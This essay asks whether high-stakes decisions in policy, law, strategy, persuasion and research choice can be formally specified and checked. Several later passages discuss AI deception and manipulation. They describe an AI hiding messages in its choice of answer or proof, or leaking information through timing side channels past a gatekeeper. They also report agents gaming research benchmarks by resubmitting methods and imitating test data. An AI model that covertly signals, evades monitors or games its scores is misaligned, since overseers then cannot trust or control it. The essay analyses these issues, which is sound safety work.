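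In all three cases, the formal part follows Jackson's rule for requirements, which is that the conclusion follows if the assumptions about the world are true. In science, unlike engineering, the facts about the world are usually what researchers are trying to discover. An engineer can look up how well brakes grip a wet road, but a researcher needs the study partly because it isn't yet known whether fitness was the only common cause.

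### Consistency as a target

This makes it hard to say what a proof about a large scientific model should establish. In the plan for ARIA's research programme, Ammann lists climate, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy as possible subjects, and notes that the evidence about them is mixed and their causes uncertain. For such models, the plan suggests verifying consistency rather than correctness. It does not elaborate, but other parts of it suggest what this might involve. When many people or AI agents edit a model, the software should identify which constraint a conflicting change violates. While the model is in use, a monitor should check whether new observations are consistent with it.

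A program can check a scientific model for contradictions even when nobody knows the truth about what is being modeled. For example, some epidemic models divide a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. A program can check that the three groups always add up to the whole population. It can also check that the part of the model that predicts infections and the part that predicts demand for hospital beds assume the same length of illness. Different teams often build these parts, so such mismatches are easy to introduce. GRIM and statcheck check published statistics for similar inconsistencies.

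Consistency is much weaker than correctness, however. Suppose that early in an epidemic, each infected person infects β others a day and a share γ of the infected recover each day. The number of infected people then grows at a rate of β − γ. One team estimates that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, while another estimates 0.3 and 0.1. Both models are internally consistent, and both predict growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But each infected person infects β/γ others in total, which is about 1.7 in the first model and 3 in the second. In the simplest theory, the epidemic starts to shrink once a share 1 − γ/β of the population is immune, which is 40% in the first model and 67% in the second.

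A government deciding how much vaccine to buy would need to know which model was right, but both would pass a consistency check. The monitor might eventually rule one out as the epidemic slowed, but by then the government would have placed its order. Measuring how long people stay infectious would be quicker, since the average is about three days in the first model and ten in the second.

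## Policy advice and strategy

A government that knew which epidemic model was right would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing an infection. Policy advice mixes questions like this with questions a program can answer. In law the two are fairly easy to tell apart, because choosing a rule and applying it are usually separate jobs. Ministers decide how generous a benefit should be, and an agency then works out what each family gets.

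### Applying an existing rule

In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present a programming language for the second job. They designed it for what they call computational law, such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the text defines its terms and applying it takes little human judgement. Such a law is already close to a formal specification. The main difficulty is its layout, because statutes give a general rule first and scatter the exceptions through later articles. Catala lets programmers write the exceptions in the same order, next to the text of the law, so lawyers can follow the code.

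*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses a simplified income tax as an example. The rate is 20%, but households earning up to $10,000 pay 10% and those with three or more children pay 15%. If a household earns $9,000 and has four children, both exceptions apply and neither has priority, so Catala reports a conflict. An ordinary program might apply whichever rate the programmer wrote first, and the programmer would have settled a legal question without noticing.

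Merigoux and colleagues encoded the 27 articles of the social security code that define French family benefits. Their results matched the official simulator's in every case they compared. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it had missed an exception for one-child families in overseas territories.

French housing benefits are more complicated, and more than 5.5 million recipients get about €18 billion a year from them. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*, turned 106 pages of legislation into 7,000 lines of code, which took up to two months of one person's work. They found that a decree gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and that a table was missing. The government corrected both. A program that followed the decree exactly would have used the wrong amount, because the error was in the specification.

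Goutagny and colleagues then built a tool that generates households until it has tried every path through the rules. It produced 186,390 of them in under seven hours and found one conflict. If a tenant shares a bedroom with roommates, the rules for shared flats and the rules for single rooms both apply. A program can find this conflict, but an official has to resolve it. Merigoux had already found it by hand and asked the authorities, who thought the case unlikely and gave no interpretation.

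The tool also caught all 20 faults that Goutagny and colleagues planted in the code. Those faults created conflicts or left cases without a rule, the kinds of error the tool checks for. If a programmer misreads the law but writes a consistent program, a lawyer has to notice that the results are wrong, which isn't easy. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 law students a short introduction to Catala and some code with a reversed inequality sign. Seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, and only two of those seven spotted the error. The students had never programmed and were reading American tax law in a French course, so trained officials would probably do better.

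Language models may make it cheaper to translate law into code. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, consider this feasible, but they scored the models' code mainly by its similarity to human code. In one of their examples, the human version of a rule expires on 1 October 2023 and the model's version at the end of the year. The two look almost identical, but the model's version would apply the rule for three months too long. Lorenzo and colleagues also point out that code in Catala commits the programmer to one interpretation of the law. An agency that has to pay people needs a single interpretation, but this is a disadvantage to a lawyer who wants to argue for another.

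Applying a rule also involves some choices. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of the same housing benefits, identifies three kinds of small, unnoticed choice that programmers make when they translate the law into code: being imprecise, simplifying, and making things invisible. For example, the application form asks for a child's date of conception, probably to make the calculation easier, even though this is medical information. Officials also told Merigoux and colleagues that if the benefits agency cannot implement a rule, the ministry rewrites it. Benefit law therefore fits into code so well partly because officials have already adjusted it.

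Government use of Catala is still at an early stage. By March 2026, the project had completed two proofs of concept, one with the benefits agency and one with the tax authority, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The "Catala" project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). But even with a complete and correct encoding, a minister would still have to judge whether €59.47 is the right amount.

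### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is probably the best-known formal tool for choosing a regulation. It is the estimated harm, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A regulation that costs $80 for each ton it prevents is worth having if the social cost is $190 but not if it is $51.

The estimate comes from a chain of models. The first projects population, economic output and emissions. The second works out how the emissions change temperatures and sea levels. The third converts those changes into harms, such as deaths and lost crops, and puts a price on them. Analysts run the whole chain twice, the second time with one extra ton, and the difference in year t is the damage Dₜ that the ton causes in that year. They then add up the damage in all future years:

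social cost = sum of Dₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

r is the discount rate, which makes later damage count for less. The same $1,000 of climate damage in 100 years is worth about $138 today at a rate of 2%, $52 at 3% and $8 at 5%.

Economists often break the rate down as

r = δ + ηg

where g is how fast people's consumption will grow. The number η expresses how much less an extra dollar matters to someone richer, and δ is how much less a person's welfare counts merely because they live later. Suppose g is 1.5%. Someone who sets δ to 0.5% and η to 1 gets a rate of 2%, while someone who sets them to 2% and 2 gets 5%. Growth is a forecast, which evidence can improve. But δ is a moral view about future people, and no measurement of the climate will settle it. Other economists prefer to take r from the interest rates that people accept in markets. That makes it measurable, but they still have to argue that rates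 on loans between living people should decide what we owe to people born in 2120.

Official US figures have varied widely with these choices. They ranged from $42 to $190 per ton under Presidents Obama and Biden, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. The government's interim estimates of 2021 were $14 at a discount rate of 5%, $51 at 3% and $76 at 2.5%. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency used newer models and lower rates, and got $120 at 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. At 2.5%, the one rate in both sets, the newer models raised the figure by more than half. The rest of the rise from $51 to $190 came from the lower discount rate. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and used rates of 3% and 7%, which lowered the figure to about $1 to $7.

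The US now has no official figure. President Trump disbanded the working group responsible for it in 2025, and Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that new guidance revoked the $190 estimate. That guidance, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), says that agencies will need to put a price on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. When they do, they must follow rules from 2003, whose standard discount rates are 3% and 7%. At 7%, the $1,000 of damage is worth $1.15. In February 2026 the government also revoked the finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which was the basis of federal climate regulation. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026), in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*, expected legal challenges to the repeal.

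Clark argues that the estimates are too uncertain to weigh against more concrete costs. He lists eight sources of uncertainty, including future growth, population, the discount rate and whether emissions are changing the climate at all, though climate scientists regard that last question as settled. Leaving the damage out of a cost-benefit total has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is a more extreme assumption than any of the disputed discount rates, even if it is reasonable to worry that a single dollar figure hides the uncertainty. Friedman reported in the New York Times that Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped to develop the measure, objected that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. That objection is too generous to the old figure, which depended on a discount rate that isn't simply a fact.

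### What a checker could certify about carbon

A checker could still confirm the arithmetic, including bounds on rounding errors, and check that the assumptions are consistent. For example, the growth rate g appears in the discount rate and again in the model of damage, because richer people have more to lose and more to spend on protection. If an analyst assumes fast growth in one place and slow growth in the other, the result is meaningless, and a program can catch the inconsistency.

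Perhaps the most valuable check is of sensitivity. Suppose a project costs $30 today and prevents $1,000 of damage in 100 years. It is worthwhile if

1,000 / (1 + r)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 30

which holds for any discount rate up to about 3.57%. A checker can certify that sentence completely, given the damage. An adviser could then tell a minister exactly what the decision depends on, and people who disagree about the discount rate could all accept the advice. They would still disagree about the project if some of them favoured 2% and others 5%.

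Ammann accepts that specifications involve choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs, and wants research on fair ways for the people affected to make those choices, including formulas that combine their preferences. A program could check that officials had applied such a formula correctly. But the formula reflects a view of fairness, and nobody can ask most of the people whom a ton of carbon dioxide will harm in 100 years what they prefer, because they have not been born.

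### Exploitability as a certificate

Strategy seems harder to specify than policy, because the result depends on an opponent who is trying to win. For one kind of game, however, there is an excellent certificate. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Every such game with finitely many possible strategies has a value v, the average result when both sides play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is how far below v its average result can fall against the most damaging opponent:

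exploitability = v − worst average result

Rock, paper, scissors has a value of zero. Someone who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even on average against anybody, so their exploitability is zero. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 per round.

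To check a strategy's exploitability, a program needs only the strategy and the rules. It tries each of the opponent's three moves and takes the worst result. It can ignore opponents who mix their moves, because the result against a mixture is an average of the results against single moves and can't be worse than the worst of them. The check doesn't require predicting the opponent or knowing how the player found the strategy, so exploitability works as a certificate even if an untrusted AI wrote the strategy.

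*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper, describes the largest success of this kind in a game people actually play. Heads-up limit hold'em is a form of poker with two players, fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The program, Cepheus, played against itself on a computer cluster for 68.5 days. Its final exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it, was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. If the big blind, the basic stake, is $10, that is about one cent a hand.

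"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game "essentially" solved because nobody could notice a flaw that small in a lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Even playing perfectly against Cepheus, this person would have more than a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

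The certificate also revealed a weakness that did not show up in matches between programs. Against Cepheus, a 2009 program lost 19 thousandths of a big blind per game, slightly less than the 22.5 lost by its 2008 predecessor. But its exploitability was 441, compared with 267 for the older program. Beating the available opponents is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is safe against a new opponent.

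### Several players and mixed interests

Most strategic advice concerns situations that differ from this game in several ways. Preposterous Universe's *A Simple Form of Poker "Essentially" Solved* points out that poker with more players, or with unlimited bets, is much harder to solve. Adding players increases the computation needed and also weakens the guarantee itself. Suppose three people divide $300 by majority vote. Any two can agree to split the money and leave the third with nothing, so the most that anyone can guarantee themselves is zero. A checker could certify this for every strategy, good or bad, so the certificate would not help someone decide what to offer. Programs can play well without a guarantee, as the poker program Pluribus did when it beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, but people then have to judge them by their results.

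Mixed interests cause a different problem. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to arm. If both disarm, each gets 4. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Arming guarantees a country at least 1, while disarming could leave it with 0, so the strategy with the best certificate is to arm. If both countries follow this advice, each gets 1 instead of the 4 it could have had. The certificate is correct, but it protects against an opponent who wants to do as much harm as possible. This opponent would also prefer to disarm if it trusted the other side, and the government wanted advice about whether to trust it.

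The calculation also needs a complete list of moves. The rules of poker provide one, but no general has a list of everything an enemy might try. A certificate for a military plan would cover only the moves the planners had thought of.

A country can calculate what a strategy guarantees in the worst case without knowing what its rival wants, because the worst case depends only on how much the country itself values each outcome. It does need to know those values, though. A cabinet may be unable to say how many casualties an island is worth, and its members may disagree.

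### AI models in wargames

Researchers who test AI models in simulated crises therefore have no measure like exploitability for scoring them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had five models run imaginary countries and scored each action by how far it escalated the conflict. All five escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three more recent models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of them.

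These scales are formal enough for a program to add up the points, and the results are a good reason not to let such models command anything. But an escalation score is a poor specification of good strategy. A threat that makes an opponent back down can earn the same points as one that starts a war, and immediate surrender would score very well.

Another way is to compare the models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) reports on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, played by 214 national security experts and by language models. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. However, the experts' choices are a doubtful standard for judging the models, because the experts have never fought such a war and nobody can rerun a real crisis to find out whether another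 option would have been better. Even if a model always agreed with the experts, that would show only that its advice was conventional.

### Robust decisions and fixed limits

Defenders of formal methods can reply that advice does not need a perfect objective. Robust decision methods, which researchers at RAND and elsewhere developed for problems such as water supply, test each plan against many possible futures to find one that does tolerably in all of them. One version uses regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The adviser picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, so people don't have to agree on how likely each future is.

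Of the two epidemic models that fitted the same data, one required 40% of people to be immune and the other 67%. Suppose vaccine for 40% of the population costs $400 million, vaccine for 67% costs $670 million, and an epidemic that the vaccine fails to stop costs $700 million. The table gives the regret in millions of dollars.

| Plan | If 40% is enough | If 67% is necessary | If the vaccine fails | Largest regret, first two futures | Largest regret, all three |
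|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy none | 300 | 30 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Buy for 40% | 0 | 430 | 400 | 430 | 430 |
| Buy for 67% | 270 | 0 | 670 | 270 | 670 |

With only the first two futures, the best choice is to buy for 67%. This is progress, because the government gets an answer without knowing which model is right, and a program can check every number. But if somebody adds a future in which the virus mutates and the vaccine fails, the best choice becomes to buy none. The method ignores probabilities, so this happens even if the chance of the mutation is one in a million. The advice therefore depends on which futures are on the list, and someone has to decide that a one-in-a-million future doesn't belong there.

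The answer depends less on which futures are included when one mistake costs much more than the other. If an unchecked epidemic would cost $2 billion, buying for 67% has the smallest regret with or without the third future. Robust methods therefore help most when one plan is better under nearly any reasonable assumptions, and a checker can show a government whether such a plan exists.

A partial specification asks for less. A country could require that any plan for its fuel supply satisfy

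stock ≥ 30 days of normal use, on every day of the plan.

A gatekeeper can enforce this limit without judging whether a plan is wise. If an AI adviser proposed running the stock down to five days' supply because it expected prices to fall, the gatekeeper would reject the plan, however persuasive the forecast. Ministers who disagree about most other things might agree to such a limit.

The limit does not help anyone choose between the plans that meet it, which could include a plan to do nothing. It can also cause harm in a conflict, since an enemy who knows that a country will never go below 30 days of fuel knows when it will have to stop fighting. A reserve that nobody may ever use is worthless, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies. The limit would apply unless a named minister has declared an emergency, which is a kind of exception that Catala handles well. A program can check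 whether the minister has signed the declaration, but the minister has to judge whether the situation is bad enough to sign it.

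## Persuasion and the choice of research direction

An AI adviser could get a plan that breaks the fuel limit approved by persuading the minister to declare an emergency. A program can confirm that the minister signed, but people also want the minister to have signed for good reasons, not because the adviser tricked them. A gatekeeper could enforce this only if somebody defined trickery precisely enough for a machine to recognise it.

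### Defining deception and manipulation

Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in 2023, which *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates. A speaker deceives a listener about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- The speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision.
- The listener has a false belief about the proposition.
- The speaker does not believe the proposition.

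The paper illustrates this with a war game. One general knows whether their army is strong or weak, and chooses to defend or retreat. A second general sees this choice but not the army's strength, and attacks only if the first retreats. A weak army can therefore avoid an attack by defending, which makes it appear strong.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. The second general believes the army is strong if they act as they would knowing it was strong, and would act differently knowing it was weak. The first general intends to prevent an attack if that was their reason for defending. The test is whether they would have retreated whenever the army was weak if the second general was never going to attack.

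Both tests depend on what somebody would have done in different circumstances. A program can work this out for a game, where it has the rules and both players' strategies. Engineers can also test an AI adviser by running the same model again, telling it that the minister has already decided, and seeing whether its advice changes, though the model might detect the test. But nobody can repeat the minister's decision under different circumstances. Officials could ask what the minister believes, but people don't always report their beliefs accurately, and the checker would still need to establish whether the belief was false. If the adviser forecasts that fuel prices will fall, nobody will know for months whether the forecast was right.

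The definition rightly concerns beliefs rather than sentences, because people can deceive with true statements. A company whose contracts renew automatically can truthfully say that nine in ten customers renew, and let people infer that the customers are happy. A checker that verified every sentence would miss this. However, an AI system that believes its own mistakes can mislead millions of people without deceiving anyone under this definition.

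Manipulation is broader still. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) describes it in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are the easiest to formalize. An engineer draws a diagram of what affects what, and the system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward. For example, a recommender system may get more engagement by making its users more predictable. If the diagram is right, a program can find such an incentive in it without access to anyone's mind.

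This test is too broad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, because its reward usually depends on what they do. Even a maths tutor rewarded for its pupils' exam results has this incentive.

Adding intent should separate the tutor from the manipulator, but intent is hard to define. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote a definition under which a system has intent if it "can be understood as" reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether the same system meets this definition. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could instead come from the designers, the product or the user, or that foreseeable harm could replace it, as in negligence law. A court can work with evidence of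 this kind, but someone would have to decide which effects the designers should have foreseen before a checker could test for them.

Covertness looks more promising, but some manipulation is not covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. If a company has instructed its chatbot to promote one brand, a program could at least check whether the user was told. Franklin and colleagues give the counterexample of guilt trips, which still work even though the target often knows exactly what is going on.

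Harm can be too small to notice on any one occasion. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes someone who stays on a platform longer than they want to and doesn't get the laundry done, which hardly matters once but can add up to years of scrolling. A limit on the harm from each session would miss this, and a limit on the total would require estimating what the person would otherwise have done with the time.

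### What persuasion experiments measure

Changes in people's opinions are much easier to measure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

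Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and about 30% of claims were inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of methods. The persuasive models worked largely by packing their messages with information, and a model that produces many facts quickly may get more of them wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. If the errors are only a side effect of producing so many facts, a gatekeeper that blocked inaccurate claims might leave most of the persuasive power intact.

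AI can now also surpass humans at persuasion, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports.

These effects are necessarily averages, because an experimenter can't observe what the same person would have thought without the conversation and has to use a control group instead. The comparison shows the effect on the group as a whole but not the effect of any one conversation, and a gatekeeper has to accept or reject conversations individually.

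An average also doesn't show whether a chatbot changed people's minds in a good or bad way. Two chatbots might each raise average support for repairing a bridge by 10 points, one by describing a real inspection that found cracks and the other by inventing an inspection. A rule that no chatbot may move average opinion by more than 5 points would forbid both. The same rule would allow a chatbot that moved half its users up by 20 points and the other half down by 20, since the average change would be zero.

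*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses a shift in belief as a measurable sign of manipulation. That makes sense in a study where the researchers gave the AI a hidden objective, because they already know the influence is illegitimate. Outside such a study, a large shift might only mean the advice was good.

### The one-bit argument

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* instead proposes leaving the AI almost no room to influence anyone. It addresses the worry that a very capable system could hide a message or a harmful effect in an answer that passes every check. For instance, if 1,000 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the AI could encode a message in its choice of schedule.

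Ammann proposes that the gatekeeper demand two proofs, one that the answer is correct and one that no other answer is. With S as the specification, the second proof must show that

for all x and y, if S(x) and S(y), then x = y.

The AI can then only give the correct answer or decline to answer. This choice conveys at most one bit of information, however long the answer is, because the question determines the correct answer.

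Some of the tasks in earlier sections have only one correct answer. A list of numbers has only one sorted version, and the example with two power plants had only one cheapest plan once plant B had a minimum output. The gatekeeper should check the proofs and then throw them away, since one answer can have many valid proofs and the AI could hide a message in its choice of proof.

Many useful tasks have several acceptable answers. If there are k of them, the AI has k + 1 options, including declining, so it can convey at most

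log₂(k + 1) bits.

That is one bit for a single answer, two bits for three answers and almost ten for 1,000. Ammann allows for this by suggesting a limit on the entropy of the AI's choice, which is the average information it contains. The formula gives the maximum entropy, so a gatekeeper that knows k doesn't need to know how the AI chooses.

A tie-breaking rule could bring the number back down to one bit. The specification might accept only the alphabetically first schedule that is good enough. But somebody would then have to prove that no earlier schedule is good enough, which may be as hard as proving optimality.

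The bits also add up, so the limit over n uses is n × log₂(k + 1). An AI that answers one question a day, each with a unique answer, could convey up to 365 bits in a year, enough for about 45 characters of ordinary text. With 1,000 acceptable answers to each question, it could convey more than 3,600 bits, or several sentences. Limiting the total therefore requires limiting the number of questions as well as the bits in each answer.

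Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked in reply how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. (Shah also asked how much economically valuable work would be left if people used such systems only where they could prove uniqueness.) A model that allowed any reaction to any message would be sound, but the gatekeeper would then reject everything. No existing theory of the mind can reliably rule reactions out.

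Another commenter suggested that the one-bit argument already contains such a model: no message of fewer than N bits can take control of a person. This is much simpler than a theory of psychology, and it may well be true for small N. But nobody knows a safe value for N, and it presumably depends on the time allowed, since a thousand bits in a minute could be more dangerous than a thousand bits in a year. The limit also restricts only how many answers the AI can choose from, so a one-bit answer could still start a war if a general had asked whether an attack was coming.

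The same commenter raised the problem of side channels, ways for information to get out other than through the answer. An AI might answer some questions faster than others, or use more energy on them. If an observer can distinguish 1,000 delays, the timing alone conveys almost ten bits, far more than the answer. The gatekeeper could release every answer at a fixed time, but engineers would have to think of each channel before they could close it. Researchers who study the AI's internal workings would open another channel, because they would be reading material from the AI that no proof had restricted.

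None of this makes persuasion formalizable. There is no uniquely correct speech in favour of a tax cut, so a gatekeeper of this kind would block an AI from writing one. Ammann accepts this kind of limit and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots.

### Judging research proposals

The question of what to research next also has no unique answer, but for a different reason. A proposal's value depends on results that nobody has yet. Even after the chosen project is finished, nobody knows what the rejected one would have found.

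Without results to compare, researchers have tested AI models against expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, for which they estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77%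 of the time.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the models Baig and colleagues tested, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. No other model was clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. This is probably because the models preferred whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

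General ability doesn't seem to help much. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, but with 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even that may be bad luck. If it isn't, the model has consistent preferences that run against the experts', rather than no judgement.

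The test may also underestimate both the experts and Fable 5. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. People usually take longer to decide how to spend a year. The commenter also noted that Fable 5 wrote little before answering and seemingly had no web search.

### Research with a score

AI does much better when someone has already decided how to measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training methods that reduced ten known faults of language models, such as sycophancy and deception, in a small model without making it less capable. Each fault had several public benchmarks.

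For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method could not do well by neglecting one benchmark. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

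The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

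This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while the agents search for methods.

That leaves people with the hardest decisions about direction, such as whether sycophancy was worth a benchmark and what the benchmark should count. The deception benchmark measures whether a model under pressure states something it privately knows is false. This resembles the third of Ward's conditions, but it doesn't require a listener to believe the statement, and a model could pass while still misleading people with carefully chosen truths. Using several benchmarks helped with this kind of gap, because when the agents worked on only one, their methods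 did not generalise.

The agents also sometimes tried to raise their scores without making real improvements. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of their work, and Chen and colleagues excluded these cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark.

### Whether experts are a standard of correctness

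A program can compare a model's choice with the label in TASTE, but this only checks whether the model prefers the proposal that a particular researcher preferred, which may not be the one that would do more for safety. Baig and colleagues use human judgement because they see no alternative for the tasks that are hardest to verify.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

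p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 77% if p is about 0.87, which would make the experts a good standard, but also if p is about 0.13, because experts who are nearly always wrong agree just as often. The second value is far-fetched, though experts in a young field could share a mistaken theory about which work matters. Experts who trained in the same programmes and read the same papers probably don't judge independently, in which case their agreement is even weaker evidence about p.

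The filtering also means that the 77% applies only to pairs with a clear gap in the scores and a confident judge. Those pairs are useful for testing whether a model can recognise a weak proposal, but a funder's difficult decisions are between proposals that experts rate about the same.

Other researchers have tried different standards. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores that peer reviewers gave to the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals, so it also relies on expert opinion. *TastyBench* uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations, and describes this proxy in its summary as probably flawed. Citation rates at least reflect what happened after a paper came out, but they also favor fashionable topics and famous authors.

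*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models took up the same tasks and methods as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. This comparison would count an excellent idea that nobody else had as a failure. To check for this, the study had experts review proposals without knowing which came from AI, and they rated the ideas that no human paper shared lowest. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experts were predicting whether the ideas would succeed, and nobody had carried them out.

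*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gives models 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 recent papers and records whether they choose the same step as the authors, consistently choose the other, or switch when the order changes. It does not label any choice correct. Where models disagreed with the authors, they often favoured scaling a result up or generalising it. These results help show what an AI would do with a research budget, but they give a gatekeeper no grounds for accepting or rejecting its choice.

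## Are the most consequential decisions the hardest to specify?

Advising a minister and choosing what to research can affect millions of people, and both are hard to specify. Sorting a list affects almost nobody and is easy to specify. Cases like these suggest a general argument against relying on formal checking:

1. The most consequential decisions tend to be one-off and new, people disagree about their aims, and the results depend on how other people react.
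2. Nobody can formally specify decisions like that.
3. If nobody can specify a decision, a checker can't prevent its worst outcomes.
4. Formal checking therefore misses what matters most.

The assumption about worst outcomes is easy to overlook, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Wicked problems, judgement and measurement

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, provided much of the vocabulary in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973). They called a problem tame if people can tell when somebody has solved it, as with finding a checkmate in five moves. They called problems of public policy wicked, and gave ten properties of them. Six bear on specification:

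- Nobody can state the problem fully without already having solutions in mind.
- No rule determines when the work is finished.
- Solutions are better or worse, not correct or incorrect.
- The consequences spread for years, so no test of a solution is final.
- Every attempt counts, because nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it.
- Nobody can list all the possible solutions.

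Simon's well-structured problems have a definite test for solutions, and most of the properties on Rittel and Webber's list come down to wicked problems lacking one. But a problem can be wicked without being important. Their examples include changing a school curriculum as well as fighting crime, and a family that disagrees about where to go on holiday also has a fairly wicked problem.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of his 1976 book, he held that computers should never make important decisions. In passages quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ELIZA, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of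 them right, but on grounds "no human being should be willing to accept". His objection in those passages doesn't depend on such decisions being hard to compute.

Weizenbaum was just as clear in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a hostile review by another AI researcher. He saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He compared computer psychotherapy to lobotomy, which also "cures" some disorders, and feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. A perfect specification of successful therapy would hardly have changed his mind. His argument is about who should decide, so it gives little support to the claim that important decisions are hard to specify.

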